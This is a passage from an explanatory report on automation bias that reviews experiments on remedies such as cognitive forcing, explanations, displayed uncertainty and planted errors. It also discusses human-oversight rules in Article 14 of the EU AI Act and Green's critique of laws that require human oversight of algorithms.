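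Participants also found the system more complex with cognitive forcing, rating its complexity at 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without it. The benefit was less consistent among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. They got better at spotting the ingredient to remove when the AI system was wrong, but not significantly better at choosing both that ingredient and its replacement.

Later experiments have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes one with 373 participants in which three forms of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the 2026 heart-sound study, answering first didn't help either. Answering first may do little for people who don't trust their own judgement enough to keep their answer.

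### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation of an AI system's answer could help people spot a mistake, but it could also persuade them that a wrong answer is right. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) with about 100 online participants for each version of each task. One task was to judge whether beer reviews were positive or negative. People working alone were right 82 percent of the time, and the AI system was right 84 percent of the time. People who saw the system's answer and confidence score were right 89 percent of the time. When the system also highlighted the words that most influenced its answer, people were right 88 percent of the time.

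The explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened with law school admission questions, where people had written the explanations. Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for the two most likely answers when the system was unsure. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

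Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that such explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. They varied this effort using mazes. The AI system suggested an exit and, for some participants, also highlighted the route. If the suggested exit was wrong, the highlighted route crossed a wall.

In the hardest mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a line is much easier than solving a large maze. The route made no clear difference in easy and medium mazes, perhaps because people could easily solve those themselves. Written directions such as "left, left, up" were no better than no explanation, even in the hardest mazes.

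These results fit the rule that checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. The highlighted route reduced c, the effort of checking, and higher pay increased L, the loss from a wrong answer. But a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see that a line has crossed a wall. A language model's explanation of a diagnosis may be wrong in ways that only an expert would notice. A link to the exact test result behind a claim would be more like the highlighted route, because it would make the claim easier to check.

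The form of an explanation also matters in medicine. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists diagnosed best when a language model showed its reasoning step by step. Lists of possible diagnoses, a familiar format for doctors, made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

Many systems also display how uncertain they are, which helps only if the displayed uncertainty is higher when the system is wrong and people respond by checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty can fail to make people check. When a language model's answer marked uncertainty about individual pieces of text, people agreed with the model more often. When it marked uncertainty about relationships stated in the answer, they clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They may have taken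 the marks as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial in which three of six recommendations contained deliberate errors, doctors did better when they saw ratings from other AI systems. The size of the benefit is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9 percentage points). These doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy, so the trial cannot show which information helped.

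### Planting errors in real work

An employer can also plant errors in ordinary work to see whether staff catch them. Anthropic did something similar when it showed testers a dangerous command among the usual permission requests.

Planted errors might also keep people alert, since people catch a larger share of failures when failures are more common. Suppose someone reviews 100 documents a day and one in 1,000 contains a real error. They come across an error about once every ten working days. If their employer plants nine more in every 1,000 documents, they come across one about once a day. The monitoring experiments are only indirect evidence for planting errors, because they changed how often the system really failed.

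A good score on planted errors can be misleading. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the score measures only how well staff detect the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Staff may even get worse at noticing other kinds if they learn what the planted ones look like. If staff miss a planted error, the employer also has to remove it before it does harm.

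### Comparing the remedies

This table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence, starting with the strongest. A remedy near the top does not necessarily have the largest effect:

| Remedy | Evidence | Costs and limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Making answers easier to check** | Several experiments agree, but all used mazes | Few tasks make errors so visible, and other explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive |
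| **Teaching or warning people about errors** | Several experiments with students | Cheap, but with no clear effect on omission errors |
| **Letting people experience failures** | Two small experiments with similar simulations | Takes training time and may cause under-reliance |
| **Cognitive forcing** | One clear success and at least two failures | Takes time, annoys some users and causes under-reliance |
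| **Accountability and payment** | Mixed results | May encourage people to choose whatever is easiest to defend |
| **Displaying uncertainty** | Mixed results, depending on the design | Can replace independent checking |
| **Planting errors** | Indirect evidence only | Takes staff time and covers only known kinds of error |
| **A second person, a "Verify" prompt or an order to check** | No significant effect in Skitka's experiment | A second person is expensive and may create false confidence |

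The top three remedies are hard to rank against each other, and an employer could combine them. For example, a hospital could teach doctors about both kinds of error, let them practise on cases where the software is wrong, and link each alert to the test result behind it. We don't know whether the benefits would add up, because these experiments mostly tested one remedy at a time.

### The EU AI Act

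The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, override their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

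Making people aware of automation bias is a reasonable aim, since teaching students about the errors it causes led them to follow fewer wrong instructions. But the same teaching did not clearly reduce omission errors, in which people miss problems that the computer fails to flag, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum share of errors that people must catch.

It also isn't entirely clear who must make people aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the duty could fall on both the company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it. It suggests that the wording may be weak because researchers are still unsure what causes automation bias and how to remedy it.

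The same analysis identifies a gap in the law. Article 6 exempts some systems from the high-risk rules if they are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. One example would be software that compares a teacher's finished marks with the teacher's usual pattern. The teacher might still change a fair mark because the software flagged it, but Article 14 would not apply.

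For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks may work better than the shared monitoring in Skitka's study, where pairs watched the same flight together, but both people could still defer to the same computer.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Amendments that postponed the high-risk rules came into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). For the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator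 AKOS.

### Can the law rely on human oversight?

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such laws rest on an ability people mostly lack. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The argument has two steps:

1. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong.
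2. Requiring oversight anyway makes faulty algorithms seem safe. Agencies can adopt them more easily, and can blame a junior official when something goes wrong.

Green opposes letting algorithms make government decisions alone. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a decision and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the explanation.

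Some evidence suggests that people can oversee algorithms better than Green's first step implies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Because of a software fault, some of the risk scores they saw were wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, evidently because they had other information about the family. Most participants in the second life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues also rejected the wrong diagnosis.

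Both groups had other information to check against. The teachers, doctors and pilots in other experiments often had such information too and still followed wrong advice, so lawmakers cannot assume that oversight will work just because someone has the power to overrule a computer. Green's demand for evidence about each system is therefore sensible, even if the general claim about people's abilities is too pessimistic.

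Public approval would be slow, and an agency may keep using a worse method while it waits. But people who review a whole system can notice problems that are invisible in a single case, such as the suspiciously large number of shortfalls in the Horizon scandal.
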